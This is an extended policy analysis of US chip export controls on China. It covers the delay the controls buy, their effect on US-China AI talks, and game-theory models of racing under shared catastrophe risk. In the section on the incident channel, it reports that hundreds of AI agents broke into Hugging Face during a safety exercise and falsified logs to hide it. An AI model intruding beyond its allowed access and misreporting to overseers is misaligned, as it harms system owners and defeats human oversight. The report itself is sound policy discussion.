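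Slowing the growth of China's compute would lengthen the delay more than removing some of its chips once. If its stock of chips stopped growing (h = 1), the delay at R = 25 would rise from 1.8 years to 2.9 at the threefold rate and from 1.3 to 1.8 at the sixfold rate. This favours controls on chipmaking equipment and HBM, which limit how many chips China can make every year. A complete freeze is unrealistic, since Chinese factories are already increasing production.

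The measured lags provide a rough check on the formula. Suppose a Chinese company has a tenth of an American rival's compute and doubles it each year. For the company to lag by eight months, g must be about 16, and for a six-month lag it must be about 50. Both values are within MIRI's range for catch-up. A four-month lag would require a g of about 500, far above any of the estimates, which is another reason to think that Epoch's four-month figure is too low. If g were only 3, the lag would be more than fifteen months, so Chinese companies must be saving a lot of compute by following others. These results are imprecise because the tenfold gap is only an approximation.

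The formula leaves out theft. If a holdout steals the weights of a finished model, it can skip training and run the model on a small number of chips. The delay then ends at once, whatever the values of R, g and h.

### A moving lead and a fixed ceiling

A lead can survive algorithmic progress because the leader also keeps advancing, and the controls could slowly widen it. If Chinese compute doubled each year while American compute grew 2.5-fold, R would rise by a quarter each year, adding only about three weeks a year to the lag at a catch-up rate of 16. The 2.5-fold figure is the recent growth rate of world chip sales.

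The lag could grow much faster if AI systems took over a large part of AI research. American companies could then run more and better research systems than Chinese companies, so their methods would also improve faster. Epoch AI says this effect is noticeable at most today but expects it to grow within a few years. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, and quotes Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, as saying it may be "actually widening".

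A ceiling would have to be agreed before the same delay runs out. With R = 25, that leaves 16 to 22 months if the requirement falls three- to sixfold a year, and 8 to 11 months at the catch-up rates. BIS took eighteen months to replace the AI Diffusion Rule, and it didn't need a foreign adversary's agreement to do so.

But the catch-up rates assume that another company is ahead. If American companies stopped at the ceiling, no one would have built the dangerous system, so a Chinese company couldn't distil it, hire its builders or read about their methods. It would have to run the experiments itself, with fewer chips, and its progress would probably slow towards the lower estimates for the industry as a whole. At R = 25, a fall in g from 16 to 3 roughly doubles the delay, from 11 months to nearly 22. The real rate could be lower still, because the companies with the most compute have made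 many of the industry's big discoveries and would no longer be making new ones of this kind.

The same chip controls would therefore buy more time if the United States stopped than if it raced ahead. Even if it stopped, Chinese companies could keep combining methods that are already public and learning from one another's open models, and some American researchers might move to a country that let them continue. Limits on AI research could slow progress further, if governments could enforce them.

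Racing ahead has the opposite effect, because each new American model shows others what is possible and gives them more to copy. If the American government wanted both a lead and a ceiling, each advance would make the ceiling harder to hold, unless American companies kept their strongest models and methods secret.

### Why a few months might be enough

Defence against hacking is the best-documented use for a short lead. AISI calls the lag a preparation time, in which people with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model capable of exploiting them. Once such a model is published, it is too late for other precautions, because the developer can't recall the weights and users can remove the safeguards. In an October study listed by Epoch AI, researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users into working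 attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Software companies could plausibly learn to deliver fixes faster within half a year, so a delay of that length is useful even if it can't be repeated.

Each month of a lead also matters more when AI is improving faster. scaling01 cites an estimate that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a country with an eight-month lead has models that can complete tasks four times as long as its rival's models can.

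Having more chips also preserves part of the American advantage. Even if Chinese models caught up on benchmarks, the United States could still run more copies of its own models to do research or defend its networks.

A lead also gives the United States time to be careful. If American companies are eight months ahead, they can spend three months testing a dangerous model and still be ahead. If they are level with their rivals, any pause puts them behind, so a company or a president would find it much harder to justify one. For anyone who wants a ceiling, this is probably the best argument for chip controls, because an agreement takes time to negotiate and a government that fears losing its position next month is unlikely to wait for one.

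But the controls do not require American companies to use the time this way, and it would be hard to know how much time there was. Serious estimates of the lead in 2026 range from four to eleven months, so a government that planned to use six months of it could run out before the six months were over. It would be safer to start with work that would still be useful if the lead were shorter than expected, such as fixing vulnerable software and protecting model weights from theft.

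## Do the controls make an agreement with China more or less likely?

The extra months that chip controls provide are useful to a negotiator only if China will negotiate. Supporters of the controls think that a shortage of chips gives Beijing a reason to. Critics think the controls have led Beijing to see every proposed limit on AI as a way of holding China back. American and Chinese officials have been meeting about AI since 2024, with the controls in force throughout, and the results don't fit either view well. The two governments have made several small agreements, which would be surprising if the critics were right, but none that limits compute.

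### Chips as something to trade

Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that the heads of China's top AI labs have been open about how short of compute they are, and that some say they may never catch the Americans. A shortage like that gives Beijing two reasons to accept a joint limit. The limit would stop American companies from pulling further ahead, and Washington might offer chips or equipment in return. China would have no use for that offer if it could already buy all the chips it wanted.

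Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, described a more ambitious version in a 2024 essay. A coalition of democracies would restrict its rivals' access to chips and chipmaking equipment and share the benefits of AI with countries that joined it. The coalition would keep adding members until even its worst adversaries were better off accepting the same terms as everyone else. The Cairo Review quotes and rejects this plan, warning its supporters of "a rude awakening".

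Chris McGuire, whose estimates of Huawei's output appeared earlier, said after the September 2026 summit that its modest results might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. According to VOA, he said this was because the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If that belief is what stops Beijing from bargaining, tighter controls should help by making catching up look less likely.

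A large gap in AI can also strengthen China's bargaining position, because China could ask for more if it were further behind. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in earlier negotiations, including those over China's entry into the World Trade Organization, in which Beijing pleaded that it was behind and won terms that Washington later regretted.

Another problem is that Washington can't take back a chip or a machine once it has delivered it. If it gave China HBM or lithography machines in exchange for a ceiling on AI development, China could later use them to exceed that ceiling. Washington would do better to make its concessions in stages, or to offer something it could withdraw.

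### Chips as a reason for distrust

The Cairo Review's essay, written in mid-2025, argues that American policy has blocked and will keep blocking an international regime for AI safety. Rules that the whole world accepts require the participation of China's government and companies, and the controls have pushed both away. Many American policymakers believe that the first country to build human-level AI will gain a decisive and lasting advantage, and they have said openly that they want to keep China from building it. Officials in Beijing know this, so they have reason to suspect that a US proposal to limit training runs serves the same purpose.

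Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser and an architect of the controls, accepts part of this. He told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese see any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap". But he was describing their attitude to American limits in general, so lifting the chip controls might not change it much.

Each government's public statements make the suspicion worse, because the stated US aim is incompatible with China's stated idea of fairness. BIS says it wants to maintain American "technological superiority". China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said in September 2026 that fairness between the two countries means "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a Chinese state-media supplement in the Los Angeles Times.

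The critics also expect the leverage to run out. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators broadly agree that more curbs will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Chatham House argues that developers who are short of hardware find more efficient methods, which makes the hardware a weaker bargaining tool. Both processes are real but slow. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030, which would give Washington several more years to bargain with chips that China can't make.

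Distrust could lead to conflict as well as prevent an agreement. The Cairo Review suggests that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes their chips. This is speculation, but it shows why other governments may not feel safe with a US lead, even if Washington does.

### What the two governments have agreed

| Date | Occasion | What the two sides committed to |
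|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials' talks in Geneva | Nothing |
| November 2024 | Leaders' meeting in Lima | Keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Summit in Beijing | Hold a dialogue between the two governments on AI |
| September 2026 | Summit in Washington | Exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents |
| 19 November 2026 | Leaders' meeting in Shenzhen | Nothing new on AI in writing |

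None of these commitments limits compute, and none includes any means of checking that the other side complies.

The Geneva talks are the best evidence for critics who say the controls make an agreement less likely. Xi Jinping had seemed serious about an emergency channel for AI when he met Biden in California in 2023, and the large American delegation arrived in Geneva with high hopes. Four people who attended said the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls.

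But supporters of the controls can also cite the Geneva talks as evidence for their view. The Chinese delegates showed what they wanted by bringing up export controls, and American officials had said beforehand that their technology policies were not up for negotiation. Beijing may have indicated what it wanted in return for an agreement, and Washington may have declined to discuss it.

The two delegations may also have had different aims. The foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side, while the White House National Security Council and the State Department sent technology officials, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* concludes that China treated the talks as part of steadying the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, and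 that the Americans treated them as specialised work on risk.

The nuclear accord came six months later. It was easy to make because it required neither side to give up anything it wanted. Even so, Biden and Xi reached it two years into the chip controls, and it held the following month, when BIS restricted HBM exports and China responded by banning exports of gallium and germanium to the United States. Asia Society blames the end of the Geneva channel on the change of administration in Washington, and Sullivan says the incoming Trump team showed little interest in continuing the talks, so chips were not the main reason it ended.

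A new American model revived talks between the two countries. Anthropic's Mythos, which is unusually good at hacking, alarmed officials in both capitals in the spring of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times. In May, Trump and Xi agreed to open a dialogue on AI, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. Chip scarcity may have helped, since Remler says Mythos impressed some Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". Still, the agreement looks more like a response to a shared danger than a bargain over chips.

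China's version of the September text, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), has three sentences on AI, two on the dialogue and one on the incident channel. The White House version is nearly identical but calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two side by side. Neither version defines an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it's unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

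Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested to VOA that the US and Chinese governments notify each other when an autonomous AI agent gets into computer systems without permission. In one recent case, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who also spoke to VOA, would require notification only for incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

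Either version needs information that the governments don't reliably receive. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* notes that no US federal law makes AI developers report safety incidents. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides oversight among several agencies, and many of the country's best technical experts work at private institutes that can't demand access to a company's models.

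The channel might still last longer than the one in Geneva. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, studied earlier arrangements between the two countries, including one between their militaries on safety at sea, and found that such dialogues survive if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. Incident reports fit that description, but a limit on compute is much broader and would bind the most valuable companies in both countries.

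Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new rule on rented chips took effect. Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader. In its account of the meeting, Beijing called for more coordination on AI safety and for keeping the technology under human control, and did not mention the chip rules, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

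The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on television afterwards that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. That would go well beyond the nuclear accord. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put it in a written statement, so Bessent's account is the only evidence. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he had said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That would also go further than the September text.

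Xi came to Shenzhen to talk about AI safety even though Washington had just cut Chinese companies off from a large share of their best chips. This is evidence against the claim that controls make cooperation impossible. But it doesn't show that controls give Washington leverage, because there is no sign that Washington asked for a limit on AI in exchange for softening the rule.

### Minerals against chips

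The United States has used its technology controls as bargaining power, mostly to obtain minerals, including rare earths. Manufacturers need these metals for the strong magnets in motors, missiles and many other machines. China refines most of the world's supply, so it can also restrict something other countries need.

In September 2025 BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. China replied in October with a rule much like America's foreign direct product rule. Companies anywhere would need a Chinese licence to export goods containing even small amounts of certain Chinese rare earths. At the end of that month, after talks in Kuala Lumpur, Trump and Xi agreed to suspend both measures for a year as part of a wider truce over tariffs. According to The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*, the understanding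 was that Washington would hold off on new technology curbs and China would keep exporting critical minerals.

The September 2026 summit extended the truce to 10 January 2027. If the truce lapses, China could bring back its rare-earth controls, an extra 24 percent tariff on American goods, port fees on US-linked ships, and sanctions on American firms, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026).

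Each side can accuse the other of breaking the bargain. American officials complain that rare earths are arriving too slowly, and the White House fact sheet reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) lists the shortages as unresolved. Shipments remain far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025, according to Emarat Al Youm (2026), a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates. Analysts it cites think Beijing prefers to carry out its promises gradually and keep some ability to apply pressure later. Washington, meanwhile, issued the rule on rented chips on 16 November, and that rule is hard to describe as anything but a new technology curb.

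China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", as Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported the next day. According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed, and it promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, but it also asked for a return to consultation. On 30 November Beijing announced that exporters of certain walking robots and their key parts and software will need licences from 29 December. Restrictions on some AI and biotechnology products may follow. It isn't clear whether these are the countermeasures the ministry promised.

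China has also turned down chips that the US was willing to sell. In July 2025 the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that letting Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again was part of a deal over rare-earth magnets. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying it. In November 2026 Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders" for the more powerful H200 as China tries to build up its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

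This is a serious problem for any plan to offer China chips in exchange for a concession. Beijing seems willing to accept a shortage of Nvidia's second-best products now so that Huawei has customers and China depends less on American licences later. Its reaction to the rental rule suggests that it values access to the best chips much more.

As of early December, Trump and Xi's next chance to settle any of this is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Patrick (2026) reports in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* that Washington has cut back the agenda so that the summit serves mainly as a setting for their meeting. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty (2026). On 4 December he said only that China would be represented in some way, according to the Greek site MyPortal (2026).

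If they do meet, the rental rule could easily become part of a deal on minerals. The comment period and the deadline for existing data centres both run past the summit, so Washington could soften the rule without reversing anything it has already enforced. Such a deal would help American manufacturers get magnets, but Washington would lose bargaining power it might have used to get a limit on AI.

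### What China proposes

China's plans for governing AI would spread computing power more widely. In its Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in July 2025, Beijing calls on countries to build more data centres and other digital infrastructure, share open-source technology and help poorer countries develop AI. The plan also supports safety measures, including risk assessments, testing, rules graded by level of risk and sharing information about threats, but it sets no limit on the size of training runs or the amount of compute a country may hold.

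On the day of its release, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with its headquarters in Shanghai. He listed the chip shortage among the obstacles facing AI. Policymakers in Washington see that shortage as a tool for managing AI's dangers, while Li treated it as one of the problems international governance should solve. At the following year's conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world. Their governments may well prefer an offer of more computing power to a request to accept less.

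The foreign ministry took a similar position when it confirmed the new dialogue with Washington in May 2026, saying the two countries should work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance. China could also argue that a slowdown is mainly America's responsibility. The Los Angeles Times notes that Chinese companies, under state guidance, have concentrated on applying AI in particular industries, while the large American developers race to build systems that can do any intellectual work. Sullivan thinks this difference is real, but Remler doubts it and thinks Chinese companies would compete harder at the frontier if they had the compute.

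Beijing seems to take the danger more seriously than its delegates did in Geneva. Delo reports that China's internet regulator has called for safeguards against loss of control, and that the government has sent officials into AI labs to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. Companies would still be free to train any model they liked under such restrictions.

Chinese experts differ over how much the chip dispute should matter. Xiao (2026), deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should go on alongside competition. She finds it remarkable that the two governments went more than two years without official talks. According to a document from the centre, one country could mistake a cyber incident caused by AI for a deliberate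 attack by the other, and small groups could gain biological capabilities that once required a state laboratory. Fudan University (2026) calls the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's, told The Straits Times that frequent summits are worthwhile if they build working arrangements that don't need a president to settle every dispute. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University doubts that anyone can easily change the strategic competition, and wants to stop domestic politics from making it worse. Chen Hong of East China Normal University is harsher. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, he calls the November rule hasty and part of a containment policy, driven by domestic pressure and rivalry between American departments. Global Times is a state newspaper that favours such views, but all these experts work at Chinese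 universities, and their disagreement seems real. The more hopeful ones want dialogue and shared warnings, which would not restrict either country's compute.

### Why the leverage hasn't produced a limit

Neither government has publicly proposed a joint limit on compute, so the absence of one doesn't prove that the controls prevented it. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that there was almost no support among American policymakers even for formal discussions with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-take-all race. Trump has since agreed to a dialogue, but he also says that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He therefore wouldn't ask for a cap on training even if Beijing trusted him completely.

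Leverage also works poorly if the US doesn't say what it wants in return. BIS's conditions for selling chips to China don't specify what limit on China's own AI development would get the controls lifted. Congress may soon make a deal harder, because the MATCH Act would put controls on chipmaking equipment into law and leave the president less to offer.

The November rule gave Washington a better concession to offer China. BIS could license large rentals of computing power for a limited time and refuse to renew the licences if China broke a deal. That solves much of the problem of withdrawing a concession, because a data centre can cut off a tenant.

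There is little evidence that anyone designed the rule with this in mind. According to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, Rush Doshi, who worked on China at Biden's National Security Council, attributes the rule to the scandal that led Nvidia's Jensen Huang to resign that month. The scandal concerned his relationship with a businesswoman whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence, an accusation Beijing calls a smear. Chen Hong also blames American domestic politics. If both are right, Beijing has little reason to see the rule as a first step in negotiations.

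As Washington uses them now, the controls probably make a limit on compute somewhat less likely. They confirm Beijing's suspicions, and Washington is using the bargaining power they create for trade. Dropping them unconditionally would be a poor remedy, because Chinese distrust of American limits extends beyond chips and Washington would give away the most valuable thing it can offer. Washington would learn more by offering renewable licences for rented chips in exchange for a cap on training runs that applied equally in both countries. If China refused those terms, that would be much better evidence of deep mistrust than anything that happened in Geneva. But Washington can't credibly make the offer yet, because no federal law limits what American companies may train.

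## How would a shared belief in catastrophe change the incentives?

Many American policymakers think the United States can't stop building more powerful AI because China would carry on and win. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, disputes this argument but fairly describes its logic, which is that each side would like to stop but expects to do better by continuing, whatever the other does. The argument changes if both governments believe the technology could cause a catastrophe that neither would escape, and a small game-theory model shows how much.

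### Two states, two choices

The United States and China each choose to restrain or to build. Each cell lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second. A payoff measures how good the outcome is for that state.

| | China restrains | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If China builds, the United States gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. Building is better by 1 either way, and the same is true for China. Both countries therefore build and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

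Suppose both governments expect that if anyone builds, there will be a loss of d that falls equally on both. The loss is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by how bad it would be, so a 5 percent chance of losing something worth 200 gives d = 10.

| | China restrains | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | −d, 4 − d |
| **US builds** | 4 − d, −d | 1 − d, 1 − d |

If China restrains, the United States now gets 3 by restraining and 4 − d by building, so it does better by restraining whenever d is above 1. Joint restraint is then stable, because neither state can gain by changing its own choice alone. But joint building is also stable. If China builds, the United States gets −d by restraining and 1 − d by building, so building is better by 1 however large d is.

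What each state does now depends on what it expects of the other. Let p be the probability, in American eyes, that China restrains. The United States should restrain if

3p − d(1 − p) ≥ p(4 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − d)

which simplifies to

p ≥ 1/d

Restraint always lowers a state's payoff by 1, and it avoids the loss of d only if the other state also holds back. At d = 2, restraint makes sense only if a government thinks its rival is at least 50 percent likely to hold back. At d = 10, 10 percent is enough. A government that believes more strongly in the danger needs less trust, but it always needs some. If it is certain its rival will build, it should build too, even at d = 1,000.

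Abraham, Kavner and Moon modelled the race in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND. In their model, too, joint restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first, according to a summary by Tan (2025) in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this situation a trust dilemma. They argue that anyone who thinks superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage should also expect a race to raise the risk of war and of losing control of the AI.

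The payoffs of 0 to 4 are only illustrative, and the required trust is sensitive to the payoff for a state that restrains while its rival builds. Suppose falling behind is much worse than the first table assumes, so that this payoff is −4 instead of 0 before subtracting d. At d = 10, the required trust then rises from 10 percent to 36 percent. The required trust therefore depends a good deal on whether the winner of an AI race would dominate the loser. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think this is far from obvious. If they are right, the required trust is closer to 10 percent.

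### Is it too late once the race has started?

Tan thinks fear of catastrophe won't stop a race that is already under way. By then, each side assumes the other is going ahead. The catastrophe would hit both sides whoever caused it, so it cancels out when either side compares going ahead with holding back. The right-hand column of the second table shows this, with a choice between −d and 1 − d. Tan concludes that a bigger catastrophe even widens the range of cases in which rivals rationally deploy a system they expect to do more harm than good, and that smaller disasters along the way won't deter them.

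The reasoning is correct if a government cannot influence its rival's choice. But Tan gets this result by treating the rival's acceleration as the default, which amounts to setting p at zero. Washington and Beijing make many decisions over several years, and each can watch and respond to the other.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a full stop to top speed, while safety research advances at a fixed pace slower than that top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the main kind the paper studies, in which firms react to current positions. At moderate risk, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety research. At high risk,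 keeping pace is still an equilibrium, but racing is not.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can lower the risk by slowing down, so the risk doesn't cancel out as it does in Tan's. The model is about firms, but they think their results might apply to the United States and China. They also find that faster progress in safety research favours pacing, because each firm then gives up less by waiting.

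### When only one state believes

Suppose the United States believes that d is 10 and China believes it is zero. China will build regardless of what the United States does. If the United States knows this, it can expect −10 from restraining and −9 from building, so it builds too, just as it would if it saw no danger.

The difference is in how much the United States would concede for an agreement, since joint restraint would raise its payoff from −9 to 3. China would also gain, getting 3 instead of the 1 it would get from a race. But it could get 4 by secretly building while the Americans kept their word. A sceptical China might therefore accept a limit, though it would keep to it only if it expected the losses from cheating to exceed the extra 1 it would gain. Such an agreement depends heavily on whether the United States could detect cheating and respond in time.

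The first table also assumes that both states would rather restrain together than race, even without the threat of catastrophe. A government that expects AI to make its country rich might not share that preference. If China valued joint building at 3.5, it would refuse a limit unless it was compensated for the difference of 0.5. The United States, with 12 to gain, could easily cover that. It could compensate China with licences for rented chips, and offering them would be worth far more to a president who believed in the danger than to one who wanted only a lead.

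A shared belief in catastrophe can also fail to change behaviour if neither government knows that the other holds it. For example, both governments might put d at 10, but each might see only a 5 percent chance that the other agrees, and expect a sceptic to build. Each needs at least a 10 percent chance that the other will hold back before it does so itself, so both build, and each takes the other's building as proof that the other is a sceptic. Confidential briefings that persuaded both leaders separately would leave them in this position. Each would also need to learn that the other had been persuaded, which is a reason for scientists from both countries to assess the danger together and in public.

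### Whose system causes the catastrophe?

The game assumes that a second builder adds nothing to the danger. That makes sense if the first dangerous system decides everything. But if each project could go wrong separately, or if competition makes both sides careless, a second builder adds a further loss, m. The condition for restraint becomes

p × d + (1 − p) × m ≥ 1

At d = 2 and m = 0.5, the required trust falls from 50 percent to 33 percent. If d and m are both above 1, a state should hold back even if it is sure its rival will build, because stopping makes the state itself safer whatever other states do.

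A belief in catastrophe helps if both states hold it but creates a problem if only one does. If the United States thought its own project added greatly to the danger, it would stop alone. China, seeing no danger, would then get 4 by building and have no reason to accept a limit worth 3. The United States would also have lost its threat to resume, which had made an agreement attractive to China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome in such cases.

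Some models, such as the one in *To regulate or not* (2019), assume that only the developer who skips safety procedures suffers if something goes wrong. In the two-state game, that assumption would make restraint the better choice for each state as soon as d passed 1, whether or not it trusted the other. Tan's proposal to make developers pay for the harm they cause works in a similar way, by turning part of a shared loss into a private one. But it is hard to see who could collect the payment from the United States or China.

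Governments may also believe in the danger but think their own systems are safer than a rival's. Suppose each state thinks the risk depends on which system is finished first, with an expected loss of 2 from its own and 10 from its rival's. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. Each state would then need to be 83 percent confident that the other will hold back before it does so itself, compared with 50 percent if it expected a loss of 2 from either system. If a state expects a loss of only 0.5 from its own system, it should build regardless of what the other does.

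A warning that AI is dangerous in Chinese hands gives Americans a stronger reason to race, and the same warning about American companies would have that effect in Beijing. To support restraint, the shared belief would have to be that nobody, including the country hearing the warning, yet knows how to control such a system.

### The leader and the laggard

The game treats the two states as equally strong, though the real ones aren't. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a game in which one state starts ahead. Each state either pauses or races, and if the winner raced, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. C is the harm from that catastrophe, on a scale where the benefit of winning safely is 1.

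Under their formulas, a joint pause between equal states becomes stable once C is above about 1.6, assuming the winner takes everything and both states are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence. Each state still needs to trust the other until C reaches about 8.9, above which it should pause even if the other races. These thresholds are low for an event that might kill everyone. Governments that still race must either discount the catastrophe heavily or think it much less likely than 15 percent.

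If the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning when both states make the same choice, it should pause on its own once C is above about 1.4, since it will probably win anyway and has little to gain from taking risks. The laggard should keep racing until C reaches about 3.6, because taking risks is its best chance of catching up. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Above about 3.6, both pause.

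China would then have to fear the catastrophe more than the United States does before it stopped, and the export controls make stopping harder by keeping China behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support from a laboratory experiment, in which participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Participants also based their choices on their opponent's earlier ones. They risked very little, so this is modest evidence about how governments would act when facing a disaster.

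Roussel and colleagues treat C as a fact that both states know, and leave differing beliefs to later work. They also assume a single decision, so the leader can't pause and then punish the laggard for racing. If the leader could see the laggard racing and resume, the laggard would have less to gain from it.

### Racing with less care

States can also compete by choosing how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model of this. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its system then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

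A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is 1/n of them. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

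s = μ / (e × n)

with s capped at 1. More teams and more enmity both mean less safety. A larger μ means more, because skill then counts for more than haste. The table applies the formulas for all three cases that Armstrong and colleagues study, with μ = 1.

| Risk of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
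| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, a shared belief in catastrophe lowers enmity, e. Outcomes are placed on a scale from disaster to success, so if disaster looks worse, a rival's success moves closer to the top. If C is the loss from disaster, as before, and W is how much worse it is to lose safely than to win, then e = W/(1 + C). If a team first thinks that losing is as bad as disaster (W = 1, C = 0), then comes to see disaster as a loss as large as the gain from winning (C = 1), e falls from 1 to 0.5. For two teams that don't know their capabilities, this cuts the risk of disaster from 50 percent to zero. The risk falls by less if they know their capabilities.

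A team is less careful when it knows a rival is close behind than when it knows nothing about its rivals' progress, because it has a reason to cut corners. On this view, inspectors who told each side how far the other had got could increase the danger.

Fudenberg and Koh find the reverse. In their model, a firm that can hide new capabilities for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, so pacing is harder to sustain. The results differ because the teams in the older model choose only once and can't respond to what they learn. Two governments keeping to an agreement would choose repeatedly, so the newer result is the better guide. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement needs.

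### Knowing where the danger starts

In all these models, people know what counts as building. In practice a government would have to decide how much further it could safely go, and the economist Scott Barrett has shown that uncertainty about this can undo the benefit of a shared fear. His subject is climate change. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, gives each country a payoff of

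b × Q − c × q²/2

where q is the country's own cut in emissions and Q is the total cut by all countries. If Q falls short of a threshold, a catastrophe costs every country a further X.

With 20 countries, b and c set at 1, and a threshold of 600, each country has to cut 30. A country that thought only of itself and ignored the catastrophe would cut 1. If it did this while the others each cut 30, it would save 449.5 in costs and lose 29 from the extra gradual warming, a net gain of 420.5. But its defection would also trigger the catastrophe. If X is larger than 420.5, no country wants to defect, and a treaty only has to make sure that everyone aims for the same total. Barrett writes that "nature herself enforces an agreement". If X is between 50 and 420.5, avoiding the catastrophe is worthwhile for the group, but each country would rather let the others make the cuts.

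Uncertainty about X changes nothing, provided countries go by its average. Uncertainty about the threshold changes a great deal.

| Where the threshold lies | X at which eliminating the risk is worthwhile for the group | X at which countries would do it without enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 600 | 50 | 421 |
| Between 590 and 610 | 55 | 8,703 |
| Between 500 and 700 | 113 | 11,560 |

If countries know the threshold for catastrophe, one that does slightly too little causes the catastrophe. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range, that country saves money and raises the probability of catastrophe only a little. Every country can reason this way, so together they may cross the threshold even though they agree on how terrible that would be.

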